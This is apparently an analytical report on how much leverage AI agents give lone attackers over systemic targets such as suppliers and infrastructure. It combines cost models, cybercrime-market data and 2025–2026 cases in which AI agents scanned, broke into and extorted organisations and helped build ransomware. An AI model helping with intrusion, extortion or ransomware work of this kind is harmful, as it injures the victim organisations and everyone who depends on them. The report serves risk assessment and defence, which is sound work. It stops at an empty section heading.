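# How much leverage off-the-shelf AI tools give individual bad actors over systemic targets

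## What leverage means and how it can be measured

Off-the-shelf AI tools are models and programs that anyone can buy, subscribe to or download. Newer ones can carry out tasks on a computer as well as explain them, and criminals use them. Researchers who study this misuse want to know whether one person with a subscription can now do what used to take a team. A narrower question is whether that person can harm systems that many others depend on, such as payment networks, widely used software, public services and financial markets.

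A case from October 2026 shows how different the two questions are. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use AI software to attack more than 1,200 websites, according to Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). The hacker's instructions on tactics ran to fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The software broke into sites belonging to more than 100 companies for roughly $5,000 in model usage, or about $50 a break-in. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, so the successful ones alone took more than 2,000 hours in total, about a working year for one employee, in a campaign that had been running for three weeks. The damage is less clear, because Reuters, which reported the story, could not establish how much data was taken from the sites. The farm-equipment maker Deere had no indication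 that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said its hacked site was standalone and held only product support information.

### The terms

An individual actor is one person, with or without tools to direct, who lacks the staff or budget of a state or an organised group. An example is a dismissed office worker with a laptop and some savings. The research organisation RAND grades attacks on a five-level scale by funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure. Hobbyists are on the lowest level, and many professional hackers who work alone are on the second. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) summarises the second level as one person proficient in information security, with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. Because RAND's scale grades operations rather than people,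 it allows for the possibility at issue here, that someone with a hobbyist's means could run a higher-level operation.

Off-the-shelf AI means publicly available models and agent software that people use without specialist retraining, such as ordinary subscription chatbots. The term also covers open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. The October hacker appears to have used both AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Claude Code, a programming agent from the American company Anthropic.

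An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with software tools, so it can carry out steps itself. A chatbot asked about a trip lists flights, while an agent can open the airline's website and book one. For hacking, the difference is large. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a set of hacking exercises, the harder of which almost no one had solved in an earlier trial with chatbots. The agent solved each exercise in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total, although no defenders were trying to stop it.

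A systemic target is a system that many others depend on, so its failure or corruption harms people who were not attacked directly. If a payroll company stops working, employees of its client firms go unpaid. Hardware can also be a systemic target. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that created security risks on a huge scale because so many computers relied on Intel and ARM-based processors.

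Leverage is the harm an actor can cause per unit of their own money, time, skill and accomplices. A prankster who empties an office tower by setting off a fire alarm has a lot of leverage. Uplift is how much more successful or faster a person is with AI than without it, much as tax software can cut a day's paperwork to an hour. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) measured uplift in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* by giving AI tools to half of 157 participants and comparing their performance on hacking exercises with that of the other half, who did not get the tools.

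A person can get a lot of uplift from AI and still have very little leverage, like a beginner who learns in an afternoon to deface a neighbour's blog. An expert who could already bring down a shared supplier has plenty of leverage, even though AI may add nothing to what they can do.

### The accounting

Published models of AI misuse start from a simple multiplication. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attacks attempted in a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the harm per success, then subtracts the same product for a world without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) calculates the number of attacks as the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes. For a single attacker, the number of attacks is just the number of attempts that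 person makes.

Both models put whatever a successful attack costs into a single figure. For systemic targets that figure has to come apart, because the loss to the organisation that the attacker enters and the loss to everyone who relies on it have different causes:

*expected harm = targets attempted × chance of success × direct harm per success × spread to dependants*

Spread is the total loss, including losses to dependants, divided by the direct loss to the attacked organisation. It equals 1 when only that organisation suffers. Leverage is the expected harm divided by what the actor put in.

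The same expected harm can arise in very different ways, as some invented numbers show. Suppose one person attacks 1,000 small firms with an 8% chance of success each, does $10,000 of damage per success, and nothing spreads. Suppose another attacks a single supplier with a 1% chance of success, and success would do $1 million of direct damage, which spread would multiply by 80. The expected harm is $800,000 in both cases. But the first person will almost certainly do damage close to that figure, while the second has a 99% chance of doing none and a 1% chance of doing $80 million. The average doesn't show that rare case, which is the one that matters for systemic targets.

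Leverage is hard to measure partly because an attacker's money, time, skill and accomplices have no common unit. Zhang separates six attributes of an attacker: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. Comparing two attackers' leverage requires holding most of these steady and varying one, but AI companies seldom specify them well enough for that. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". The coding company Magic was unusually exact, describing a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The definition is useful, but $1 million is a hundred times the budget that RAND's scale gives a professional working alone, so a model that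 crossed Magic's threshold might still be of little help to an individual.

Harm is uncertain too, even in aggregate. Anterola and colleagues adopt an estimate of about $500 billion a year for global cybercrime, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. The two figures cover different things, and neither separates direct from downstream losses.

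### What AI can change and what belongs to the target

The number of targets is the factor the attacker most clearly controls. AI raises that number by making each attempt cheap. In the October campaign, an attempt cost about $4 in model usage, counting failures.

An AI agent can supply some of the skill that an attacker lacks, but success also depends on whether the target has patched its software and whether anyone is watching the network. An attack is a series of steps, and failure at any necessary step ends it, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Five steps with an 80% chance each give 33% overall, and perfecting one of them raises the total only to 41%. If one step has a 5% chance, perfecting all the others still leaves the total at 5%. An AI tool can therefore be very good at most steps of an attack and barely change the chance of success.

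Direct harm depends mostly on the victim, including what data it holds, how long it can survive an outage, and whether it has backups. In their central calculation, Anterola and colleagues keep the harm per successful attack fixed and let AI change only the number of attacks and their success rate. Murray and colleagues let harm vary too, and found that no single factor (attackers, attempts per attacker, success rate or damage) was the main driver of risk across nine attack scenarios. That result is weak evidence, because it reflects the AI of October 2025 and most of the estimates came from language models simulating experts. In the one scenario where human experts also gave estimates, they expected a much larger increase in risk, in places more than ten times larger. The simulated experts never made attempts per attacker the largest driver, partly because they expected law enforcement to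 notice. That judgement looks dated now that one person has targeted 1,200 websites.

Spread depends almost entirely on the target. An AI model doesn't change how many employers use a given payroll company, for example. But AI might change which targets a person can get into. Murray and colleagues call this target uplift, the ability to go after larger, richer and better-defended victims. They saw no clear sign of it in attacks on large firms using ransomware, which locks up a victim's files for payment. Their results for infrastructure were mixed. More attackers went after large facilities, but successful attacks rose less on large facilities than on small ones. Neither result covers amateurs. Before estimating anything, they excluded hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure as unrealistic, and their infrastructure scenarios assume attackers at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which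 covers well-equipped institutions. So the best-developed public model of AI-assisted hacking excludes, by assumption, the case that matters most here, an amateur attacking critical infrastructure.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Warnings about AI and crime often fail to distinguish three claims: that more people can attack, that each attacker can attack more targets, and that each attack can do systemic damage. These claims concern different terms of the sum, and a case that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

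One claim is that AI tools let more people carry out attacks. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reported on a beginner whose agents breached 14 companies, though he left serious flaws in his own work. This is good evidence that skill matters less than it did, but it doesn't show that anyone outside those companies was harmed.

The October campaign, by contrast, is mainly evidence about the number of targets. The news account describes the hacker's short instructions but not the hacker's training, so the case does not show that a novice succeeded. It provides figures for two of the four factors, with 1,200 attempts and a success rate of a little over 8%. The direct harm is unknown. As for spread, the victims were separate company websites, and a hundred such break-ins can add up to a large loss without being systemic. The engine maker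 Cummins was looking into a possible attack on a site that an outside vendor ran for it. Harm can spread through a vendor to its other customers, but Claims Journal mentions no such damage in this case.

Even careful measures can blur different claims about leverage. Murray and colleagues define volume uplift as the number of attackers times the attempts per attacker with AI, divided by the same product without it. A volume uplift of ten could therefore mean ten times as many criminals, or the same criminals each making ten times as many attempts, and the difference would matter to police. They offer no simple equation for target uplift, the measure closest to systemic harm.

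OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats these claims separately. Its section on biological and chemical weapons defines one threshold by the help a model gives "novice" actors. In the section on hacking, a model reaches the "High" level if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. Catastrophe from "unilateral actors" appears only at the next level, "Critical". A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

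Attacking many small targets could still cause systemic harm by luck. If one website in a thousand belonged to a supplier on which many others relied, someone who tried 1,200 sites would on average try about one such supplier without knowing it. Mass attacks on small targets therefore should not be assumed harmless, but this calculation does not show that they cause systemic harm. Important suppliers may be harder to break into than the average web shop, the systems that matter may be separate from the public website, and an attacker who does not recognise what they have entered may simply take the card numbers and leave. Settling the question would require evidence about who depends on the breached organisations.

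### Compared with what

Every figure for uplift depends on a comparison, and the choice of comparison can determine the result. AI's contribution is what attackers achieve with it beyond what they could have achieved without it. Before agents existed, people who wanted to break into websites used free tools, copied other people's methods or paid someone. The hacker spent $5,000 and broke into 100 companies, but crediting AI with all 100 assumes that the hacker could have broken into none of them by those other means.

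Researchers call the remainder marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues define it as the additional risk relative to existing technologies or some other stated reference point, and they ask analysts to describe the existing threat and defences before attributing any added risk to a model. When they checked seven studies of misuse against this standard, six were incomplete. They noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong, but it cannot show an increase in risk by itself. For hacking, they pointed out that automated tools for finding software flaws, some of them free, had existed for years. They judged the added risk from open-weight models in that area to be low in 2024, before the agent break-ins of 2026.

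*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) uses a similar definition, which covers only threats that AI introduces or amplifies beyond traditional attack methods. OpenAI's version is the most practical here. Its test is whether the outcome was already possible with existing tools, such as those of 2021, "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An outcome can therefore be new even when the technique is old, as might be the case if one person broke into a hundred badly maintained websites in three weeks for $50 each.

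There is no agreed baseline, and Zhang notes that shared ones are often difficult to establish. A trial's control group shows what people can do by their own efforts without AI, which is the right comparison for learning and skill, but it doesn't show what those people could have bought. Murray and colleagues build their baseline largely from records of real attacks before criminals took up AI widely, and these records already include attackers who had paid for tools or stolen passwords. That is closer to the choice a criminal faces, though the records are incomplete because attackers publish little and victims often don't disclose attacks. A baseline from 2021 also misses changes in defence, such as companies using AI to find their own flaws before attackers do, which lowers the attackers' chance of success.

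For an individual actor, the relevant comparison is with the best alternative that person could have afforded, including ready-made criminal software. If access to a comparable website had been on sale for $500, agents at $50 cut the cost to a tenth. If the going price was $50, the agents saved the hacker no money, and any gain would have to come from speed, choice of target or not having to deal with a seller.

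## What criminals could already buy without AI

A person who wants to commit a crime online but can't write the software can pay someone instead of using AI. Criminals have sold and rented tools to each other for about twenty years, and long before chatbots existed, a teenager could pay a few dollars to knock a stranger's game server offline.

### From hackers to suppliers

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes the 1980s and early 1990s as a time of few but very disruptive attacks by a tiny number of skilled individuals who built their own tools. In the 1990s beginners joined them, running programs that others had written, often with little idea of how they worked. A market in tools developed, but the tools were hard to use, so others began selling help with setting them up. Eventually the makers found it more profitable to sell the tools and the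 help together. The result was a trade in which separate sellers supply each part of a crime, which researchers call cybercrime-as-a-service.

A criminal may be able to extort a company without writing any code, because other people supply the parts. Some groups only break into networks and sell the access, while different sellers write and rent out the programs that lock a victim's files. The extortionist also needs hosting for the operation's websites, customer support for victims who don't know how to pay a ransom in cryptocurrency, and someone to turn the payment into spendable money.

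The trade in stolen bank cards split up in much the same way. Christin (2018), a computer scientist, told the US Congress that some criminals broke stolen data into lots for resale, while others sold money-laundering tutorials without handling the data. Police are still fighting suppliers like these. Fadilpašić (2026), in *27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered*, reported that in June 2026 Europol and national forces struck three platforms that provided malicious software as a service.

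### Attacks for hire

A booter is a website that carries out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for a fee, sending the target so much traffic that real visitors can't get through. The customer only has to pay and type the target into a form. The BBC's *Push to tackle online 'booter' services* traces the name to gamers who used these sites to knock opponents offline after losing to them.

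*Stress Testing the Booters* (Karami, Park and McCoy, 2015) had unusually good data on three booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks, because two had their databases leaked and the third displayed much of its activity publicly. Subscriptions normally cost between $10 and $300 a month. Together, the three services had 6,918 paying subscribers, took in about $91,500 and launched 637,381 attacks, or roughly 14 cents an attack. Most of the victims were home internet connections and game servers, but a few were government, police and journalists' sites.

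Some booters were cheaper still. Musotto and Wall (2020), in *More Amazon than Mafia*, studied the records of one that police had shut down, which they call StressSquadZ. Its prices ran from $1.99 for a trial to $249.99 for lifetime use at full power. The records show 359 payments totaling $4,067, and 183 of them were for the trial. Of 1,451 registered members, 285 paid and only 127 appear to have attacked anything. Musotto and Wall sort the buyers into amateurs, skilled non-professionals and professionals, largely by how much each person spent, so the labels are partly guesswork. One owner and two administrators ran the site, and sixteen very active members helped answer questions in a forum that worked like a help desk.

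Other booters have been much bigger. The US Justice Department seized one of them, NightmareStresser, in September 2026. *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (Greig, 2026) cites security experts who estimated it had more than 550,000 users, with prices from €25 to €19,999.

Police believe that most booter customers are minors and so prefer prevention to prosecution, according to *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025). When 21 countries acted against booters in April 2026, they sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters and made four arrests, as Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* reported.

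Hyslip and Holt (2019), in *Examining the Correlates of Failed DRDoS Attacks*, emailed people whose addresses appeared in a booter's leaked customer database. The 200 or so who gave usable answers rated their own knowledge at 7.6 out of 10 on average. About half had targeted a game and a quarter a business's server. Three quarters said the service had worked as advertised, which suggests that most customers got what they paid for. However, the sample was small and self-selected, and more than half of the respondents said they had been testing systems, which is also the booters' own cover story.

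The DDoS attacks that criminals could buy from booters were usually weak. Vu and colleagues put the price of unlimited use at around $20 a month, for attacks that typically last five to ten minutes. These can overwhelm a home connection or an unprotected server but often can't bring down a major site. Bigger DDoS attacks can do systemic harm. In August 2026, one disrupted several Norwegian government services for more than a day by hitting the infrastructure they ran on, though Greig does not link that attack to a booter.

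Closing booters down has worked only briefly. Police seized 49 booter domains in December 2022, and more than half of the sites came back, typically within a day. The seizures cut DDoS attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but Vu and colleagues found that the effect lasted six weeks at most. Anyone who wanted a booter could therefore nearly always find one.

### Rented ransomware

Ransomware is more serious and costs more to rent. Typically the developers supply the program and infrastructure, and customers known as affiliates carry out the attacks and hand over a cut of each ransom. TechRadar's *LockBit registered nearly 200 "affiliates" over the past two years* describes this arrangement at LockBit, a ransomware group that British investigators infiltrated. The National Crime Agency's *Protecting the public from serious and organised crime* adds that affiliates could build and run attacks from LockBit's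 own control system, and that the group had a public site where it threatened to publish victims' data.

LockBit's affiliates paid thousands to join, and many got little in return. The National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* covers the 194 affiliates that investigators had identified by February 2024. Of these, 148 built an attack and 119 negotiated with a victim, but 39 of the 119 seem never to have received a ransom. That leaves about 80 affiliates who may have made money and up to 114 who made none.

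All of these people had access to the same software, so the quality of the ransomware can't explain why only some of them earned money. The figures need some care because some affiliates may have joined shortly before the count, and the agency wanted to deter criminals, so it had a reason to stress how many had failed. Affiliates who collected no ransom could still have done harm, and the 39 who negotiated but were never paid had certainly attacked someone.

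### How much was really for sale

The most detailed check of whether a criminal could buy everything, as the examples of booters and LockBit might suggest, is *Plug and Prey?* (van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues, 2018). It uses data from eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, from Silk Road to AlphaBay. These markets mostly sold drugs, and excluding most of the drug listings left 44,060. The researchers labelled 1,500 of these by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. They estimated sales from buyers' feedback, so their revenue figures are minimums.

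They then compared the listings with thirteen components that a profit-seeking cybercriminal might want to buy from someone else.

| Component | What the listings mostly offered | Listings | Median price | Revenue, 2011–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash-out | Stolen card details, accounts, guides, currency exchange | 12,125 | $14.85 | $7.9 million |
| Website | Web development, private connections, hacked servers | 664 | $8.72 | $286,000 |
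| E-mail | Address lists and spam services | 550 | $7.34 | $97,000 |
| Phone | Hacked phone accounts, lists of numbers | 261 | $9.90 | $75,000 |
| Malware | Mainly ransomware | 310 | $5.45 | $58,000 |
| Botnet | Networks of infected computers, or instructions for them | 125 | $14.73 | $47,000 |
| Exploit | Code that takes advantage of a software flaw | 115 | $5.26 | $18,000 |
| Remote access tool | Programs for controlling someone else's computer | 105 | $5.41 | $16,000 |
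| App | Malicious phone apps | 144 | $5.70 | $13,000 |
| Hosting | Rented servers | 20 | $16.40 | $1,000 |
| Customer support, web injects, JavaScript malware | None found | 0 | – | – |

Ten of the thirteen components were on sale, and most were cheap. One of the missing three was web injects, which alter a bank's web page as the victim sees it. But cash-out services brought in about 93% of the money, and the other nine categories together made only around $610,000 in six years. The choice within a category was often narrow. Most of the exploits were ordinary, for example, because people who have a rare one for iPhones or the Chrome browser sell it privately or through specialised markets. This gap is important for systemic targets, because an exploit that anyone can buy for $5 probably won't get an attacker into a well-defended supplier.

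Van Wegberg and colleagues conclude that commoditization was "spottier" than people had assumed. They note that the FBI put ransomware income at over $1 billion in 2016. If anyone could have bought the parts for a ransomware business, newcomers should have rushed in and sales of those parts should have soared. That didn't happen, so something that was hard to buy must have been holding people back.

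Another possibility is that the parts were selling somewhere else. Anonymous markets suit one-off purchases between strangers, but van Wegberg and colleagues acknowledge that they work poorly for subscriptions and profit-sharing schemes. Booters generally sell subscriptions, and LockBit took a share of the profits, so the study probably misses much of the trade in the two products described above. It is better evidence about what strangers could buy in one-off purchases than about cybercrime as a whole, and its data end in May 2017.

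### What stayed scarce

Even so, much high-volume crime had come to need very few programmers per attack, because one person can write a tool that thousands of others use. Asylum Stresser, one of the leaked booters, served 3,963 subscribers in eighteen months. Hughes and colleagues describe coding as a fairly marginal skill in this economy. They add that the criminal underground rarely finds new kinds of software flaw and mostly adapts the work of academics, security companies and governments.

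The remaining work is much like running any small business. Somebody has to maintain the servers, deal with customers, advertise, and replace whatever the police seize. In *Booting the booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues recommend that police target the people who manage booters' servers. The job requires moderate technical skill, but it is tedious and brings little status, so people who can do it may not want to.

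Criminal services can have trouble collecting payment. Lizard Stresser accepted only Bitcoin, and fewer than 2% of its registered users became paying subscribers, compared with 15% and 23% at two booters that also took PayPal. One would-be customer wrote, "I want to pay via paypal real bad." Karami and colleagues acknowledge that publicity may have drawn curious people to Lizard Stresser who never meant to buy, so the payment method probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Cashing out larger sums is a separate difficulty.

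Buyers also need a seller who won't cheat them, since they can't easily complain to the police. In *Go See a Specialist?*, Van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues (2020) tried to predict how well products would sell on anonymous markets, and found that the seller's profile explained sales better than the product's features did. A newcomer might therefore struggle to sell even a good program.

### A seller who relied on AI

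AI has made it easier to become one of the sellers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a person based in the UK who used Claude, the company's AI model, to develop ransomware and had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the basic program, $800 for a full kit with a control panel, and $1,200 for a separate tool meant to hide programs from antivirus software.

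Anthropic judged that this seller depended almost completely on Claude. The seller did not appear able to write the encryption or fix complicated faults alone, yet Anthropic considered the ransomware capable. If Anthropic is right, the seller would have had nothing to sell without AI. But Anthropic presumably based this judgement on what the seller asked Claude to do, and people also delegate work they could do themselves.

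Anthropic banned the account, but it gives no figures for sales or victims and doesn't say whether any buyer used the software against a real target. The seller's asking prices don't show that anyone paid. Given the findings about trust, it would be unwise to assume that an advertisement led to a sale.

Anthropic concludes from the case that AI has effectively removed the technical barrier to developing ransomware. That may be true for people who want to make it, but people who want to use it could already buy it, and this case added one more seller. Malware on the anonymous markets had a median price of about $5 in the years up to 2017. Those listings may have been far cruder than a $400 program, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but nothing in the case suggests that AI had made ransomware cheaper to buy.

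That could change if many more sellers appeared. Hughes and colleagues describe a possible future in which AI leads to a glut of low-quality products, running on fragile code that their sellers don't understand. This competition might lower prices, but it would also make it harder for buyers to tell which products work.

### What AI adds for a buyer

AI adds little for someone who can already buy a cheap, ready-made tool. Someone who wants to knock a gaming rival offline can pay a booter, or attack-for-hire service, about $20 for a month of attacks. A chatbot might write similar code for free, but its user would still have to find servers to send the traffic, which the booter's fee already covers. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skilled criminals got little use out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts.

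AI could save criminals more on ransomware, because LockBit charged affiliates thousands to join and then took a share of any ransom. Someone whose AI model wrote equally good software could avoid both charges. But up to 114 of LockBit's affiliates already had working software and still made no money, so getting it for free would not have made their attacks pay off.

AI may help criminals more with things that the trade sold badly or not at all. Affiliates who rented ransomware still had work to do, and the anonymous markets had no listings for customer support. Buyers could place custom orders, but had to arrange each one with a seller. An AI agent that can do some of this work could replace an accomplice or a hired specialist, who costs far more than a $5 program and might cheat the buyer or inform on them.

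The October 2026 campaign, in which break-ins cost about $50 each, is also hard to compare with market prices. In the market data from van Wegberg and colleagues, hacked servers belonged to a category with a median price of under $9, but that category also included web development and private connections, and it covered whatever servers the sellers happened to have. Those prices are not evidence of what it would have cost to order break-ins at a hundred particular companies, or of whether anyone would have taken the job.

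## How AI agents let one operator attack many organisations

Sending a million fraudulent emails costs little more than sending a thousand, so a scam can make money even if almost everyone deletes it. Breaking into a particular company takes much more work, because somebody has to study its systems, try one way in after another and adjust when they fail. Long before AI agents existed, Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, distinguished scalable attacks, which cost almost nothing per extra victim, from targeted attacks, which need labour for each one. AI agents can do some of that labour.

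### When an attack pays

A criminal who wants money has a reason to attack a target if

*chance of success × value of a success > cost of the attempt*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in fifty attempts to extort a dental practice brings in $5,000. An attempt is then worth 2% × $5,000 = $100 on average. If each attempt takes $1,000 of skilled labour, the criminal loses an average of $900 and has no financial reason to target dentists. If an AI agent can do the same work for $50, each attempt makes an average profit of $50, and the criminal can make more by attacking many practices.

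The smallest payout worth pursuing is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. At a 2% chance, that is $50,000 when an attempt costs $1,000, but only $2,500 when it costs $50. A company that would pay $1 million is worth attacking at either cost, so cheaper attempts mostly endanger organisations that attackers used to ignore. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in Information Security Buzz, said that the techniques in one AI-run ransomware attack were several years old, but that "the economics of who gets attacked" had changed.

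By this reasoning, agents change little for a large payment company, which was already worth a professional's time to attack. But the money a criminal can collect from a target is a poor guide to the harm an attack on it would do. A three-person firm that maintains software for hundreds of clinics might have so little to steal that extortionists would ignore it until an attempt cost only $50.

Time also limits how many organisations one person can attack. Someone who spends a working week on each attempt can make about 50 a year and, at a 2% success rate, would succeed once. If agents made 1,000 attempts in that year, the same rate would give 20 successes.

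After breaking in, someone still has to read the stolen files, decide how much to ask for, write to the victim and collect the money. If this takes another $3,000 of labour for each dentist who pays, an attempt is worth only $40 on average and loses money even with the $50 agent. Whether agents make targeted attacks profitable for one person therefore depends partly on how much of this later work they can do.

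### Many victims in a short time

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude Code agent both to break into organisations and to extort them. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, rather than locking the victims' files as ransomware does.

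Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones and collected passwords. It also helped with lateral movement, which means going from the first compromised computer to others on the same network. It then sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote ransom notes with deadlines of two or three days. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

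Anthropic does not give the cost of the campaign or report that anyone paid. If only one of the 17 victims had paid the smallest demand, the criminal could have spent about $4,400 on each victim and still broken even. The harm Anthropic reports is the theft of medical records, bank details, Social Security numbers and government login details. The ransom notes it published are simulated examples, so they don't show what any victim received.

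Anthropic concluded that a single operator can now have the impact of an entire criminal team. This may be true of capable operators, but the case provides little evidence about beginners. The criminal had given Claude Code a file of preferred methods, which suggests some experience. OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, who likewise described a "sophisticated actor" doing alone what might have taken a team of such people.

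By October 2026, attackers could try far more targets with far less involvement. The hacker who went after more than 1,200 websites used Cairn, a free platform that coordinates AI agents. Snorre Fagerland of NorForge could watch because some Cairn users had left their control panels open to the internet. His account, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), covers more than 20 panels that were probably malicious. He also saw many that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, so finding Cairn on a computer doesn't prove a crime.

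This hacker mostly chose online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. When the agents found no weakness in one big company's main application, they looked for related systems, found a neglected one and spent hours on it until they reported getting in. Fagerland, who has worked in the field for nearly three decades, told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond a beginner running other people's programs. Claims Journal, which carried the story, also reports that another Cairn user had stolen a trove of credit card data and that a third had tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

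The estimate of about $50 per break-in is uncertain because NorForge never saw how many tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) the agents used. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) explains that the company estimated a cost of about $5 per project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%. It also warned that different groups of panels had different criteria for when a project was complete. But the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If a project cost $15 and only one in twenty succeeded, a break-in would cost $300, which is still cheap for 23 hours of skilled work.

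The estimate also leaves out the hacker's own time. Three 40-hour weeks at, say, $30 an hour would add $3,600, bringing the total to $8,600, or about $86 a site. This total is probably too high, since the hacker did almost none of the work.

It is unclear whether the campaign made money, since data theft was never established. The campaign would have lost money if the hacker could only have sold access to the sites for less than $50 each, but card details might have been worth much more. In some cases the agents also installed a way to get back in, so a site that lost nothing in October might still lose something later.

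A careless attacker can do more damage than they intended. The open panels also exposed hundreds of passwords and access keys, and when NorForge ran these through an automatic checker, 11% still worked. Anyone else who found the panels could have used the working ones against the victims.

Theft is better established in two other cases. Claims Journal reports that the Israeli company Gambit Security documented break-ins by AI agents at 25 companies in September 2026, with at least 600,000 card records stolen. The average was at least 24,000 records per company, far more than one person could sort through by hand. A month earlier, Gambit found that Russian-speaking extortionists had used Cursor, a commercial programming tool, to break into seven organisations.

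### Faster attacks on one victim

AI can also save an attacker time on a single target. In July 2026 the security company Sygnia reported that a lone attacker had taken 72 hours to compromise an organisation's cloud system, the computers and storage it rented from Amazon. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* puts the normal time at weeks. The attacker used familiar techniques and relied on AI for speed and scale.

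It isn't clear whether this attacker got any money. OODA Loop's *Lone Attacker Uses AI to Breach AWS Cloud Environment in 72 Hours* describes the extortion as successful, but ThaiCERT's *Lone Hacker Uses AI to Successfully Breach AWS Cloud Environment* (2026) mentions only an attempt.

If three weeks' work now takes three days, one person could in principle attack seven organisations in the time it used to take to attack one. But this attacker is known to have attacked only one, and the time saved is in the intrusion, not in finding a victim or negotiating. The effect on defenders is more certain. They have three days to notice an intruder instead of several weeks.

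Security researchers have reported bigger time savings on weaker evidence. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated an intrusion in which an attacker did work in under 10 hours that would normally take about two weeks. However, Unit 42 learned about the use of AI partly from the attacker, who mentioned it while negotiating with the victim and, as an extortionist, had good reason to sound formidable. In both cases, the investigators estimated the normal time, since nobody ran the same attack without AI.

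JadePuffer, another case from July 2026, is more informative about skill. Security Affairs' *JADEPUFFER* quotes Sysdig, the cloud security company that discovered the attack, calling it the first documented case of ransomware run from start to finish by a language model. An AI agent got into one server, moved to the victim's main database and encrypted data there. Sysdig said the agent recovered from a failed step in 31 seconds.

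But the agent never saved the key that would unlock the data. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026), the agent encrypted 1,342 configuration items, and nobody can recover them. Paying the ransom would not have restored the data, and the money might not have reached the attacker. Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios, in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*, that the model may have made up the Bitcoin address.

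Experts have interpreted this differently, but their views are compatible. Crystal Morin of Sysdig told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially run the same kind of operation. *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports Walton's view that a person was still directing the model and looked distinctly unskilled. An unskilled person apparently managed to destroy a company's data but failed to set up a workable extortion.

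Those mistakes ruin an attack meant to make money. A dismissed employee who wants revenge would not care about the missing decryption key, because the damage was the aim. The cost model still applies, but the value of a success is whatever the damage is worth to the attacker. Botched ransomware attacks therefore offer little reassurance to organisations whose enemies want to see them fail.

### Attacks that nobody supervised

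In April 2026, Google had not yet widely seen fully automated attacks on a mass scale, company vice president Sandra Joyce said in Mitchell's *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (2026). In November, Google announced what it believed was the first cyberattack that AI had run without a person involved at any stage. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system of several AI agents that watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws the updates fixed and automatically exploited them.

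Sysdig had already used the word "first" in July, but Google seems to mean something different by it. If Walton is right, a person was still directing JadePuffer's model, while Google describes a process that ran unattended from finding a flaw to breaking in.

Victim data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Otto doesn't report the number of victims or their losses, so the case shows that the process worked but not how much harm it did.

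If a system like this works reliably, it makes targeted attacks scalable, because the labour goes into building it and each further target costs only computing. Suppose building it takes $20,000 of work. Spread over 20 targets, that comes to $1,000 each, the price at which dentists weren't worth attacking. Spread over 1,000 targets, it comes to $20 each. Someone who couldn't afford to work on each victim separately might be able to afford this, especially if somebody else had built the system and given it away, as Cairn's author did.

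Attacks that take little effort to produce can also be ineffective. After the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most of them didn't work, and Google thought they were probably AI-generated. Someone who collects such programs has almost no chance of success, even with many attempts.

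### How many people were involved

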